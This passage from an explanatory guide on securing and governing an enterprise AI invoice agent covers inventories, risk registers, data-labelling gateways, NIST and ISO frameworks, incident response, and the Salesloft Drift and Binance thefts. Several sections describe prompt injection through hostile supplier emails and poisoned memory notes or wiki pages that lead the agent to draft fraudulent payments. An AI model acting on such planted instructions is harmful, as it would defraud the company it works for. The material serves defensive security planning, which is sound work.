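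| Approval | Head of accounts, unless the CISO blocks it | AI governance, data governance | Signed entry in the risk register, with an end date |
| Monitoring | Security for attacks, accounts for payment errors | Data governance | Logs and a monthly summary |
| Change | AI governance decides whether the approval still holds | Security, developer | New version of the inventory entry and a retest |
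| Shutdown | Head of accounts, or the CISO in an emergency | Data governance, legal | List of cancelled accounts and deleted data |

### From request to approval

The head of accounts first fills in a short form explaining what the agent is for, who will use it and which systems it will touch. AI governance gives the agent a number and adds it to the inventory. Without this entry, the security team may not know the company has the agent when a supplier announces a flaw in it. Requests don't cover every AI system, though. Megas and colleagues point out that AI features increasingly appear inside existing systems and can be hard to identify in purchased software. The purchasing department should ask about new AI features whenever it renews a software contract.

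AI governance then sets a risk level, which determines how much review the system gets. Three useful security questions come from the Rule of Two: can strangers write text the model will read, can the system reach confidential data, and can it change anything or send data out? The invoice agent gets a full review because the answer to all three is yes. For a chatbot that uses public web pages to answer questions, only the first answer is yes, because visitors can type anything into it. If the company skips this step, its reviewers may spend as long on the chatbot as on the agent.

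The data governance team lists every data set the agent will use and asks each owner for permission. It also records conditions that apply wherever the data is used, such as a contract that allows the company to use a supplier's prices only for purchasing. Megas and colleagues suggest that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. The invoice agent would therefore be confidential, because it can look up confidential prices. If nobody classifies the data, the developer will probably connect whatever is convenient, and the purchasing department may learn of it only after a leak.

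To build the threat model, the security team meets with the developer and a clerk who processes invoices, and they work back from the worst outcomes, as described earlier. The clerk may know things the engineers don't, such as which suppliers often change banks. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents and has a separate index for them. The team can use it to look for attacks it has missed, although entries may change after the comment period ends on December 18. Without a threat model, the company might buy a well-advertised prompt-injection filter and overlook that the agent can edit supplier records.

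The security team then chooses controls for the attacks on the list. The head of accounts has to take part because most controls create work for the clerks, such as processing part deliveries by hand. Each control also needs someone to maintain it. Otherwise an engineer might relax a network rule during a repair and forget to restore it, and nobody else would be responsible for noticing.

Security staff test the finished agent against the committee's limits. The developer helps but doesn't decide whether the agent passed. A company that skips these tests has only the supplier's published figures, which don't cover the company's own permissions and payment rules.

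The head of accounts approves the agent by signing to accept the remaining risk. The approval should name the model version, the tools, the permissions and the number of suppliers covered. Otherwise, a trial with five suppliers can gradually grow to 400 without anyone deciding to expand it.

### Monitoring, change and shutdown

After launch, the security team watches the agent for signs of attack, such as failed tool calls or connections to unfamiliar addresses. The accounts department tracks how many of its drafts the clerks reject. A sudden rise in rejections could come from an attack or from a harmless change in a supplier's invoice layout, so both teams should report to the same place. If neither team monitors the agent, the company may not learn of a problem until a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

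Megas and colleagues recommend sorting network traffic by whether it comes from employees, ordinary automated programs, AI, or outside the company, which makes it easier to see what the company's AI systems are doing. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether outside traffic comes from people or bots. Giving the agent its own account makes the sorting much simpler.

Even a small change to an AI system can have effects that nobody can predict without making the change and testing it. Megas and colleagues therefore recommend recording every change to the software, settings and training data. The company also has to decide which changes reopen the approval. For the invoice agent, these would include a new model version, tool, data set, group of users or purpose.

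Software can enforce part of this. The login system could block any new permission for the agent unless the inventory contains an approved change with a matching number. A developer who tried to connect a read-only agent to the payment form would get an error message. Without this check, the company could be relying on an approval that no longer matches what the agent can do.

When the company shuts down the agent, it cancels the agent's credentials, removes its connectors, and deletes its memory, search index and any fine-tuned copies of the model. It keeps the logs for as long as the law or its own rules require. Data governance advises on what to delete, and the legal department asks the supplier to delete its copies. The company should check the supplier's terms on data ownership and use before signing, because it will have little bargaining power when it leaves.

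Companies often neglect shutdown because the people who wanted the system have moved on to its replacement. An abandoned agent may still have an account that can draft payments, and nobody reads its logs. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in January, covers the whole life of an AI system. It sets out 13 principles across five phases, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

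### One inventory instead of three

Before the invoice company had an AI inventory, its security team probably kept a list of software and accounts, and its data governance team kept an overlapping catalogue of data sets. If AI governance starts a third list, the same agent may appear as "svc-invoice-02" in the security list, "accounts automation" in the data catalogue and "Invoice Assistant" in the AI inventory. When the purchasing department withdraws permission to use its price data, nobody can tell which account to block.

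The company can keep its existing software as long as every list uses the same system number and each piece of information has one team that may edit it:

- AI governance maintains the purpose, accountable person, risk level and approval dates.
- Data governance maintains the data sets, their labels, their owners and the permitted uses.
- Security maintains the model version, tools, accounts, permissions and date of the last test.

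Software should fill in the inventory's technical details where it can. If the login system reports the agent's permissions every night, the inventory shows what the agent can do today rather than what its developer planned a year ago.

To find missing systems, a company can compare the inventory with a source that the AI governance team didn't compile, such as expense records. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations:

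total systems ≈ (number in the inventory × number in the expense records) ÷ number in both

Suppose the inventory lists 40 systems and the expense records list 30, with 20 in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two sources together contain 50 different systems, so about ten are in neither. The formula assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a system more or less likely to appear in the other. Free chatbots that employees use through personal accounts are likely to be missing from both, so the true total is probably higher.

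### A risk register with a name in it

A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely it is, how much harm it would do, which controls apply and who has accepted the remaining risk. An entry for the invoice agent might cover a hostile email that leads to a fraudulent payment being approved.

The company can make a rough estimate from the invented test described earlier, in which two of 500 hostile emails led to an approved payment. If it expects 50 such emails a year and an average loss of €30,000 each time one succeeds, then

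expected yearly loss = 50 × (2 ÷ 500) × €30,000 = €6,000

Two successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the success rate is about 0.05% to 1.4%, which puts the yearly loss between about €700 and €22,000. Even that range assumes that real attackers resemble the testers and that the guess of 50 emails is right. The head of accounts can still use the estimate to see that the loss is probably thousands of euros a year rather than millions, and to compare that loss with the value of the clerks' time that the agent saves.

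The entry should also state the largest payment the agent can draft, because one successful attack could cost that much and an average would not show it. The company might let the head of accounts accept losses up to €50,000 and require the finance director's signature above that.

Megas and colleagues recommend making a human responsible for an AI system's actions. The register should name a person, not a department such as accounts, because a department can't be asked why it accepted a risk. That person also needs the power to stop the agent. Any losses it causes should come out of their budget, because otherwise they get the benefit of the agent while somebody else pays for its failures. Their acceptance of the risk should expire after a year, or earlier if the agent's permissions change or they leave.

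Risks that look small separately can add up. If five departments use the same supplier's model, each may accept a modest risk, but one flaw in the model could harm all five at once. Someone with a view of the whole company has to look for such overlaps. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, describes how to use technology risk registers as input to a company-wide risk profile that senior leaders can oversee.

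### Turning "no customer data to outside models" into a rule

Software can't enforce this policy until the data governance team has defined "customer data" and the AI governance team has defined "outside models". Suppose they decide that customer data includes names, addresses and order histories, and that an outside model is any model running on another company's servers. Under that definition, the rented model behind the invoice agent is an outside model.

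The policy seems irrelevant to an agent that deals with suppliers. However, some suppliers ship goods directly to customers, and their invoices include the customer's name and address. Enforcing the policy takes four parts:

| Part | What the company sets up | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Data label | The label "customer" on customer records and on invoices for direct shipments | Data governance |
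| Access rule | A check that stops labelled data from reaching an outside model | Security |
| Log entry | A record of each request the check allows or blocks | Security |
| Test | A nightly attempt to break the rule with invented data | Security, with failures reported to AI governance |

The software attaches the label when the data arrives, for example because the order record marks the goods as a direct shipment. Every request to a model then goes through a gateway, a program that checks requests before forwarding them. The gateway combines the labels of everything in the context:

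labels of the context = *L*(*d*₁) ∪ *L*(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*d*ₙ)

Here *L*(*d*) is the set of labels on one document, and ∪ merges the sets. One labelled invoice among 20 documents is therefore enough to label the whole context. The rule itself is short:

```
if "customer" in context.labels and model.location == "outside":
    block(request)
```

The log records the time, the agent, the person it was acting for, the model, the labels, the decision and the version of the rule. It leaves out the text of the request, because storing that would create another copy of the customer data for the company to protect.

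Each night, a test program sends the outside model an invented customer record with the correct label. The test passes only if the gateway blocks the record and logs the decision. The program also sends a harmless record that should get through, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass the first test. Finally, it tries to contact the model directly from the agent's server. The network should block this connection, or a developer could avoid the rule by bypassing the gateway.

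Blocking all direct-shipment invoices would send them back to the clerks. The agent needs only the order number and the amount, so a program on the company's own servers could remove the name and address first. The cleaned copy can lose its "customer" label if the program reliably removes everything the label was protecting. Megas and colleagues, writing about AI for cyber defence, recommend minimising sensitive data in prompts and redacting it automatically.

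The rule can't protect data that has no label. If a clerk types a customer's address into an ordinary email, the gateway will treat it like any other text. A program that searches for addresses will catch some of these cases but also raise false alarms. The company could instead treat all unlabelled data as customer data, but this would immediately stop most of its AI systems from working. It would be more practical to introduce that default one department at a time, after each has labelled its main records.

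Labels are also harder to apply when the system retrieves text by meaning. Megas and colleagues contrast this with a database query, where a developer can control exactly which fields the query returns. For customer records, a fixed query that leaves out names and addresses is therefore safer than letting the agent search documents.

The policy will need exceptions, such as a trial with a supplier that has agreed to delete the data. If the exception is written into the rule with an end date, the gateway will start blocking again when the trial is over. An exception granted by email may last for years because nobody remembers to withdraw it.

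### NIST's profile and control overlays

The three teams can base their list of controls on two NIST documents. The Cybersecurity Framework describes the results a security programme should achieve, such as "inventories of software, services, and systems … are maintained". The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) explains what AI changes about each of the 106 results, under the headings Secure (protecting the company's AI), Defend (using AI for security) and Thwart (resisting attackers' AI).

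The December 2025 draft also gives each result a priority from 1 to 3 under each heading. Assigning responsibilities, for example, has priority 1 for AI used in defence but 3 for securing AI systems. The draft calls level 3 "foundational" and warns that this does not mean low priority. Commenters found the priorities unclear, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which responds to more than 1,400 comments on the draft, says that NIST would prefer to drop them.

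NIST had planned to release the next draft in 2026. In mid-November, its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft. The new name follows the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal documents. Companies can use the 2025 draft for ideas, but its wording and structure will probably change.

A control overlay is more specific than the profile. It adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the overlay's writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, the catalogue requires a company to review an account's permissions but lets the company choose how often. An overlay for agents could set the interval at 30 days.

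NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed all five planned overlays, including those for agents, as still in development on October 20. The most detailed text was an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued in January. The invoice company could apply that outline to its fraud classifier, but there is no NIST overlay yet for its invoice agent.

NIST is also replacing its older framework for managing AI risk. On December 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment. A company that built its policies around the first version doesn't have to rewrite them until NIST finishes the second.

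### The AI Controls Matrix and the ISO standards

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a finished catalogue of controls, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). It describes 247 controls in 18 areas, including 13 controls on protecting models. The catalogue shows who should run each control, with separate guidance for the model provider, the application provider, the cloud service and the customer. The invoice company could use this division of responsibilities when it negotiates a contract.

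The matrix comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions. A company can publish its own answers in a public registry, which earns the first level of the Alliance's "STAR for AI" programme. The second level requires an audit by an outside firm. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) considers this packaging of controls with assessment and audit materials more important than the few controls that version 1.1 added.

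ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. It requires a continuing process for setting policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. An online guide titled *ISO/IEC 42001* counts 38 controls in the standard's annex and explains that the standard leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security. A certificate can therefore show that the invoice company has a process for approving agents, but not that its agent resists hostile emails.

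Bregkou reports that 145 of the matrix's 247 controls (59%) have no gap with ISO/IEC 42001, which seems to conflict with the guide. The Alliance probably counted a match wherever the standard covers the same subject in general terms. Bregkou describes ISO/IEC 42001 as setting requirements and high-level objectives, and the matrix as explaining how to carry them out. Certification to the standard therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company has done 59% of the technical work.

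ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a new standard on attacks against AI systems, on October 14. It covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what it can do, and how to detect and limit it, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. An annex matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets at risk, which would help with the threat model. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, so the invoice company would have to add the employee who changes a supplier's bank details to its threat model.

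### Matching two of the agent's controls to the catalogues

Two of the redesigned invoice agent's controls correspond to entries in the profile, in SP 800-53 and in the AI Controls Matrix:

| Control | NIST profile | SP 800-53 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice and one draft per credential | PR.AA-05, access permissions and least privilege | AC-06, least privilege, and AC-03, access enforcement | IAM-16, DSP-17 and MDS-07 (matched to AC-03) |
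| Only fixed wording in outside emails after reading prices | PR.DS-10, protection of data in use | AC-04, information flow enforcement | AIS-08, DSP-05 and DSP-10, among others |

The matches between the last two columns come from Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. Staff should check them against version 1.1, which revised some of the controls.

An auditor working from one catalogue can use this table to find evidence the company collected for another. The company can give the same test report to a customer who asks about IAM-16 and a regulator who asks about AC-03. But none of the entries requires the company to limit a credential to one invoice or use fixed wording for an email. The security team worked out those details from the threat model. A company that started from the catalogue could formally meet AC-06 with a much broader credential.

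### Whether review drives staff to unapproved tools

The AWS interviews described earlier give some support to the complaint that slow review drives staff to skip approval. Staff are more tempted to use an unapproved chatbot when approval requires more forms.

Delays build up when requests arrive faster than reviewers can finish them. Suppose the invoice company gets 12 requests a month, a full review takes 20 hours of staff time, and the reviewers have 160 hours a month. They can finish eight reviews a month, so the queue grows by four. After six months, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about three months for its review to start.

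If nine of the 12 requests are low-risk and a two-hour check is enough for each, the reviewers can clear all nine in 18 hours. They can then spend 40 hours on each of the other three, twice as long as before, and still have 22 hours left. Tiered review can therefore be faster for most staff and stricter for systems like the invoice agent.

Fast-tracking works only if the risk levels are right, and people who want a quick answer have a reason to play down the risk. Where it can, the company should use data from its systems to set the risk level. For example, the mail server can show whether an agent reads messages from outside. Reviewers can also give a random sample of fast-tracked systems a full review. With nine fast-tracked requests a month, checking about one in ten means 11 full reviews a year. If a fifth of the fast-tracked systems had the wrong risk level, the reviewers would have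 about a 91% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 20 did, the chance would fall to about 43%.

There is little evidence from real companies. In the trial of Chen's protocol described earlier, software decided on all but 6.1% of an agent's actions without a person, which shows that automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of decisions people make. But the trial covered single actions by agents already in use, not requests to approve new systems. The AWS interviews record executives' explanations for shadow AI but don't measure whether faster reviews reduce it.

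A company can test this by measuring the median number of days from request to decision and estimating the number of unlisted systems from expense records, both before and after it introduces the fast track. If decisions get faster but the number of unlisted systems stays the same, slow review was probably not the main reason staff avoided review.

### Whether frameworks reward paperwork

Security staff also complain that frameworks produce documents instead of protection. In the IANS survey of 113 CISOs, far more organisations followed NIST's AI risk framework than had defences against prompt injection. This is consistent with the complaint, but it doesn't show that the framework caused the gap, because the organisations might have had even fewer defences without it.

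The documents do take time that staff could spend on controls. At 15 minutes a question, the matrix's 320 questions would take 80 hours. NIST would prefer to remove priorities from its profile, which could add to the work for a small company by leaving it with 106 results to consider and no suggested order. NIST argues that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, and that a low rating could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its company urgently needs. Both arguments are reasonable, but each company would then have to rank the results itself, using its threat model.

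Companies also have legal reasons to produce documentation. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people who sue after a breach. A company might then document every entry to protect itself in court, whether or not the work makes an attack harder.

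AI is also making these documents easier to produce. Vance (2026), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*, reports on a draft NIST guide to using AI for analysis and profiles under the Cybersecurity Framework. Using AI this way could free staff for other work, but it also makes a long, well-written assessment weaker evidence that anyone examined the system.

The nightly gateway test is harder to fake because it passes only if the rule blocks something. A company could run a similar test on every control that software can check, and report how many passed in the past day instead of how many policies it has written. Software can't fully check some important controls. For example, a program can confirm that a clerk approved a payment but not that the clerk compared it with the order, so somebody still has to send the clerks an occasional false invoice and see what they do.

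## What happens when an AI system has been attacked?

Suppose the invoice company has relaxed its order check for small invoices and let its agent save notes about suppliers. A clerk then notices a draft payment of €4,800 for goods that nobody ordered. The clerk can reject it in seconds, but the company still has to find out why the agent drafted it, whether similar payments have already gone out, and how to prevent more.

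### How the response differs from an ordinary breach

In an ordinary breach, investigators look for something that shouldn't be there, such as an unknown program or a stranger's login. They might find neither here, because the agent logged in with its own account, used a permitted tool and stayed below its payment limit. Stolen credentials cause the same problem. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, cited in Krebs on Security (2025), says such attacks often go undetected because the intruder uses only the access the account already has.

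The investigators may also fail to reproduce the fault, because the agent may handle the same invoice correctly the next time. If the attack works 20% of the time, they need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the bad draft at least once. If it works 1% of the time, they need about 300. They should run the replays on a copy of the agent that can't reach the payment system. If the supplier has changed the model since the attack, the replays test a different system and may reveal nothing about the attack.

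When an AI agent produces a bad draft from an invoice, the cause may be something other than the invoice, such as a false page in the company wiki, a note the agent saved earlier or a new model version. Investigators can replay the task with one possible cause removed at a time and compare the results. If the bad draft appears in 18 of 100 replays with the saved note and in none of 100 without it, the note is almost certainly part of the cause. Investigators then have to find the email that led the agent to write the note.

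### The records investigators need

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full context of each call to the model | What did the model read before it drafted the payment? |
| Retrieved documents and memory notes, with their versions and sources | Who wrote the misleading text, and when? |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | What else did the agent do, and which other drafts need checking? |
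| The agent's identity, the person it acted for and the credential it used | Did the agent do this, or did a thief use its credential? |
| Model version, system prompt and settings | Can investigators replay the same system? |

The company has to save the text of each retrieved page or keep every old version of the page, because a link may lead to a page that somebody has since edited. The agent's account also must not be able to change the logs. Cloudflare (2025) describes how thieves used a stolen credential to copy its support records and then deleted the export job. Its staff could reconstruct the theft only because other logs survived.

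Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less. If each of the 600 invoices a day produces 80 kilobytes of context, the company collects 48 megabytes a day, or less than 18 gigabytes a year.

### The privacy cost of keeping them

A full log of the invoice agent's context would contain suppliers' prices, bank details, customers' addresses and everything the clerks asked. The company normally keeps this data in separate systems with separate access lists, so putting it all in one log would make a theft more damaging. Cloudflare's stolen support records included passwords and access tokens that customers had pasted into support requests without being asked, and its staff found 104 of Cloudflare's own tokens in the stolen text.

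EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In some countries, they must also involve employees' representatives before they monitor staff. The data governance team therefore has good reasons to delete the logs after a few weeks, while the security team wants to keep them for years because attackers can go unnoticed for a long time. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the thieves who copied Cloudflare's records had broken into one of its suppliers by March 2025, about five months before the supplier warned its customers. If that supplier had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost those from the beginning of the attack.

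One compromise is to keep two logs. The first contains times, identities, model versions, tool names, and the ID numbers and hashes of the documents the model read. The company keeps this log for at least a year. The second contains the full text. The company encrypts it, deletes it after 90 days, and opens it only when one person from security and one from data governance agree. If the company discovers an attack six months later, investigators can still identify the documents and rebuild part of the context from old versions of them, but they can't recover what users typed.

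The teams have to decide what the agent will log before it goes live, because they can't recover records that were never made. They also need a rule that lets the legal department suspend automatic deletion as soon as an investigation begins. Otherwise the software may delete evidence while people are still discussing who can read it.

### Containment and recovery, in order

| Step | What happens at the invoice company | Who acts |
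|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's credentials in every system and end its open sessions | Security |
| 2. Cut the tools | Disconnect the mailbox, purchasing database and payment form, and hold all unpaid drafts | Security and the developer, with accounts holding the drafts |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, memory, search index and settings | Security, while legal suspends deletion |
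| 4. Remove planted content | Delete the false note and everything the agent derived from it | Data governance and the data's owner |
| 5. Restore | Load the memory or model from a clean version | The developer, using a date that security has established |
| 6. Retest | Replay this attack, reworded versions of it and older attacks | Security |

Responders revoke credentials first, because disconnecting the agent's tools would stop the agent but wouldn't stop a thief from using a copied credential.

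If staff delete the false note before copying it, they may lose the date, source and exact wording they need to find other victims of the same email. A poisoned wiki page is more urgent because other assistants may be reading it too. The data owner should remove the page from the search index at once but keep the page itself.

The clean version has to be older than the planted text. If the planted note arrived on March 3 and the bad draft appeared on May 12, a backup from May 1 already contains the note. Going back to March 2 would remove it but also erase ten weeks of useful notes. If every note has a source label, the developer can restore those from employees and leave out those from outsiders. For a fine-tuned model, recovery may mean returning to an earlier version or retraining it without the doctored examples. A company that rents its model can only ask the supplier for an earlier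 version or switch to another model.

Meanwhile, the accounts team checks every payment the agent has drafted since March 3 and calls the bank about any that look fraudulent, because a bank can sometimes recall a recent transfer.

The earlier replays provide a baseline for judging the repair. If the attack worked 18% of the time before, it would fail 20 times in a row only about 2% of the time if the repair had done nothing. Once the agent has passed its tests, AI governance updates the inventory, and the head of accounts signs a new approval unless the CISO objects.

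### Who may switch off a system the business depends on

Stopping the invoice agent has a price, because clerks would have to process 600 invoices by hand. That is about 20 hours of work a day, or €800 at €40 an hour. If a compromised agent would lose the company €30,000 on an average day, stopping it is worthwhile when

*P*(the attack is real) > 800 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 2.7%

The company should therefore stop this agent on fairly weak suspicion. Whoever is on duty in the security team should be allowed to stop it, even at night, and should tell the CISO and the head of accounts afterwards. If only the head of accounts can make the decision, an attacker can keep using the agent until that person answers the phone.

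Shutting down a whole system can do more harm when it earns money every minute or patients rely on it, so the company might first stop only the dangerous part. The invoice agent, for example, could keep matching invoices with orders while the payment system rejects its drafts. The people accountable for the system should agree with the CISO in advance on which parts to stop, how strong the suspicion must be, and who may restart them.

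Permission to stop the agent is of little use if nobody remembers how to work without it. The company could run without the agent one day a year to check whether it still has enough trained clerks. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a survey of 600 IT and security leaders in which 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready for a major cyberattack the next day. The survey covers cyberattacks in general and comes from Sygnia, which sells help with them.

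### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chatbot, owned by the software company Salesloft, that talks to visitors on companies' websites. It passes their details to other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. To allow this, each company that uses Drift gives it a token, which works like a password for one program.

A hacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to investigators at the security company Mandiant cited by The Record. The hacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the thieves used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to copy data from Salesforce, then searched the data for more credentials. They did not need to fool the chatbot at any step. Google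 knew of at least 700 victims.

Cloudflare published an unusually detailed timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The thieves log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen token |
| August 17 | They copy the text of its support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft cancels the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce and publishes a notice |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
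| August 25 | Cloudflare goes beyond the suppliers' advice, widens its investigation and removes all Salesloft software |
| September 2 | Cloudflare tells its affected customers |

The clearest failure was that the tokens worked from anywhere. The thieves also tried to use one against Okta, a company that sells login systems, but Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control that prevented a breach. Okta benefits from promoting such controls, but this one is simple and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. It is less clear why the thieves could get the tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves entered its GitHub account or why it stored the tokens where it did.

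Detection offered less protection. In *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, Foulger (2026), who works at the security company Darktrace, describes two of its customers. At one, the thieves logged in, sent their requests and deleted a job within a minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's confirmation. Automatic blocking might not have saved the data either, because the deletion was one of the events that prompted the suggestion, and by then the thieves had probably finished copying.

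Communication between the supplier and its customers also failed. Salesloft's August 20 notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security. An administrator could easily have mistaken it for routine maintenance. Salesloft also indicated at first that the theft affected only customers who used Salesforce. On August 28, Google warned that the thieves might have every token connected to Drift, including those for email and cloud storage. A customer who had replaced only the Salesforce token would have left the others usable for another eight days.

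Cloudflare responded more broadly. It put security, IT, legal, communications and business staff under one command, disconnected every outside program from Salesforce and replaced the credentials for all its outside services. It found no suspicious use of the 104 tokens. The harder problem was that secrets had accumulated in its support records. A data governance team can reduce this risk by having software remove credentials from support requests when customers submit them.

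Containment also interrupted normal business. Salesforce blocked Drift on August 28, and Salesloft took the chatbot offline. SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* reports that the connection between Salesloft's main platform and Salesforce returned on September 7. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not remove the general weakness. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, from late October, attackers stole and used tokens from another program connected to Salesforce.

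### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the exchange's report on the attack.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they invited a second engineer to interviews for an invented job and got the engineer to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. On October 20, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the first engineer's computer and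 a third engineer's. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software, which the attackers used on October 29 to run the program that emptied the wallets.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. The rest consisted of a tampered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Binance's timeline supports this but doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have tricked the model with injected text, or they may just have asked the tool to do something the second engineer was entitled to ask for. A model that resists injection better would help only in the first case.

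Either way, the tool gave someone at one engineer's computer a route to two others. That points to excessive agency or weak access rules, and Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The deployment token was another weak point because it was stored on an engineer's computer and was enough to start the theft. Nobody stopped the attackers in the nine days between when they took over the computers and when they moved the money.

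The response to the June attack may have been too narrow. Replacing the computer removed the infection, but the attackers still knew whom to target next. Someone could have warned the wallet team's managers of this, and they could have tightened access for the whole team. Binance hasn't said publicly whether this happened.

Binance was unprepared on the night of the theft, and staff had to devise procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while it continued. The attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, too quickly for a committee to meet first. But the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets, but suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers. A rehearsed way to revoke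 wallet permissions might not have saved the XRP, but it could have reduced the later losses.

Segal, whose company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, also points out that an employee who falls for a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, which costs almost nothing and could give the security team days of extra time.

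### Reporting deadlines

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that learns of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A supplier that processes the data for the company must tell the company of a breach without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rules are in force.

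The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, described earlier, apply to manufacturers when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. They must also send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security. Constantin reports that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't cover a company's deployment of its own agents or most cloud services that aren't part of a product. It probably didn't cover the misuse of Binance's internal AI tool either, since Binance didn't sell the tool to anyone.

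The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that uses the system has to inform the provider immediately. The rules for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now companies mostly just need to plan for these reports. Even then, an incident involving the invoice agent would not need a report, but one involving a tool that ranks job applicants might.

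One attack can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose the invoice company discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that somebody used a flaw in the agent's email connector to copy the bank details of 200 self-employed suppliers. It sends the evidence to the connector's manufacturer at 14:00. Its contract with a large customer also requires it to report any breach to that customer within 48 hours.

| Deadline | Who has to report | To whom | Source of the duty |
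|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | Manufacturer | National response team | Cyber Resilience Act, first warning |
| Wednesday 9:00 | Invoice company | The large customer | Contract |
| Thursday 9:00 | Invoice company | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday 14:00 | Manufacturer | National response team | Cyber Resilience Act, fuller notification |
| Without undue delay | Invoice company | The 200 suppliers, if the risk to them is high | GDPR |
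| 14 days after a fix is available | Manufacturer | National response team | Cyber Resilience Act, final report |

The manufacturer's time limit starts five hours later because the manufacturer learns of the attack later. A bank, an insurer or an energy company might have further deadlines under its industry's rules.

Investigators will seldom know by Thursday whether the cause was an email, a note or a flaw in the connector. The GDPR allows a company to report what it knows and add the rest later, so it shouldn't wait for the replays to finish. Security supplies the facts, data governance identifies whose data was in the files, and the legal department decides which rules apply and sends the reports. Whoever takes the first call should write down the time, because the legal department needs it to calculate each deadline.
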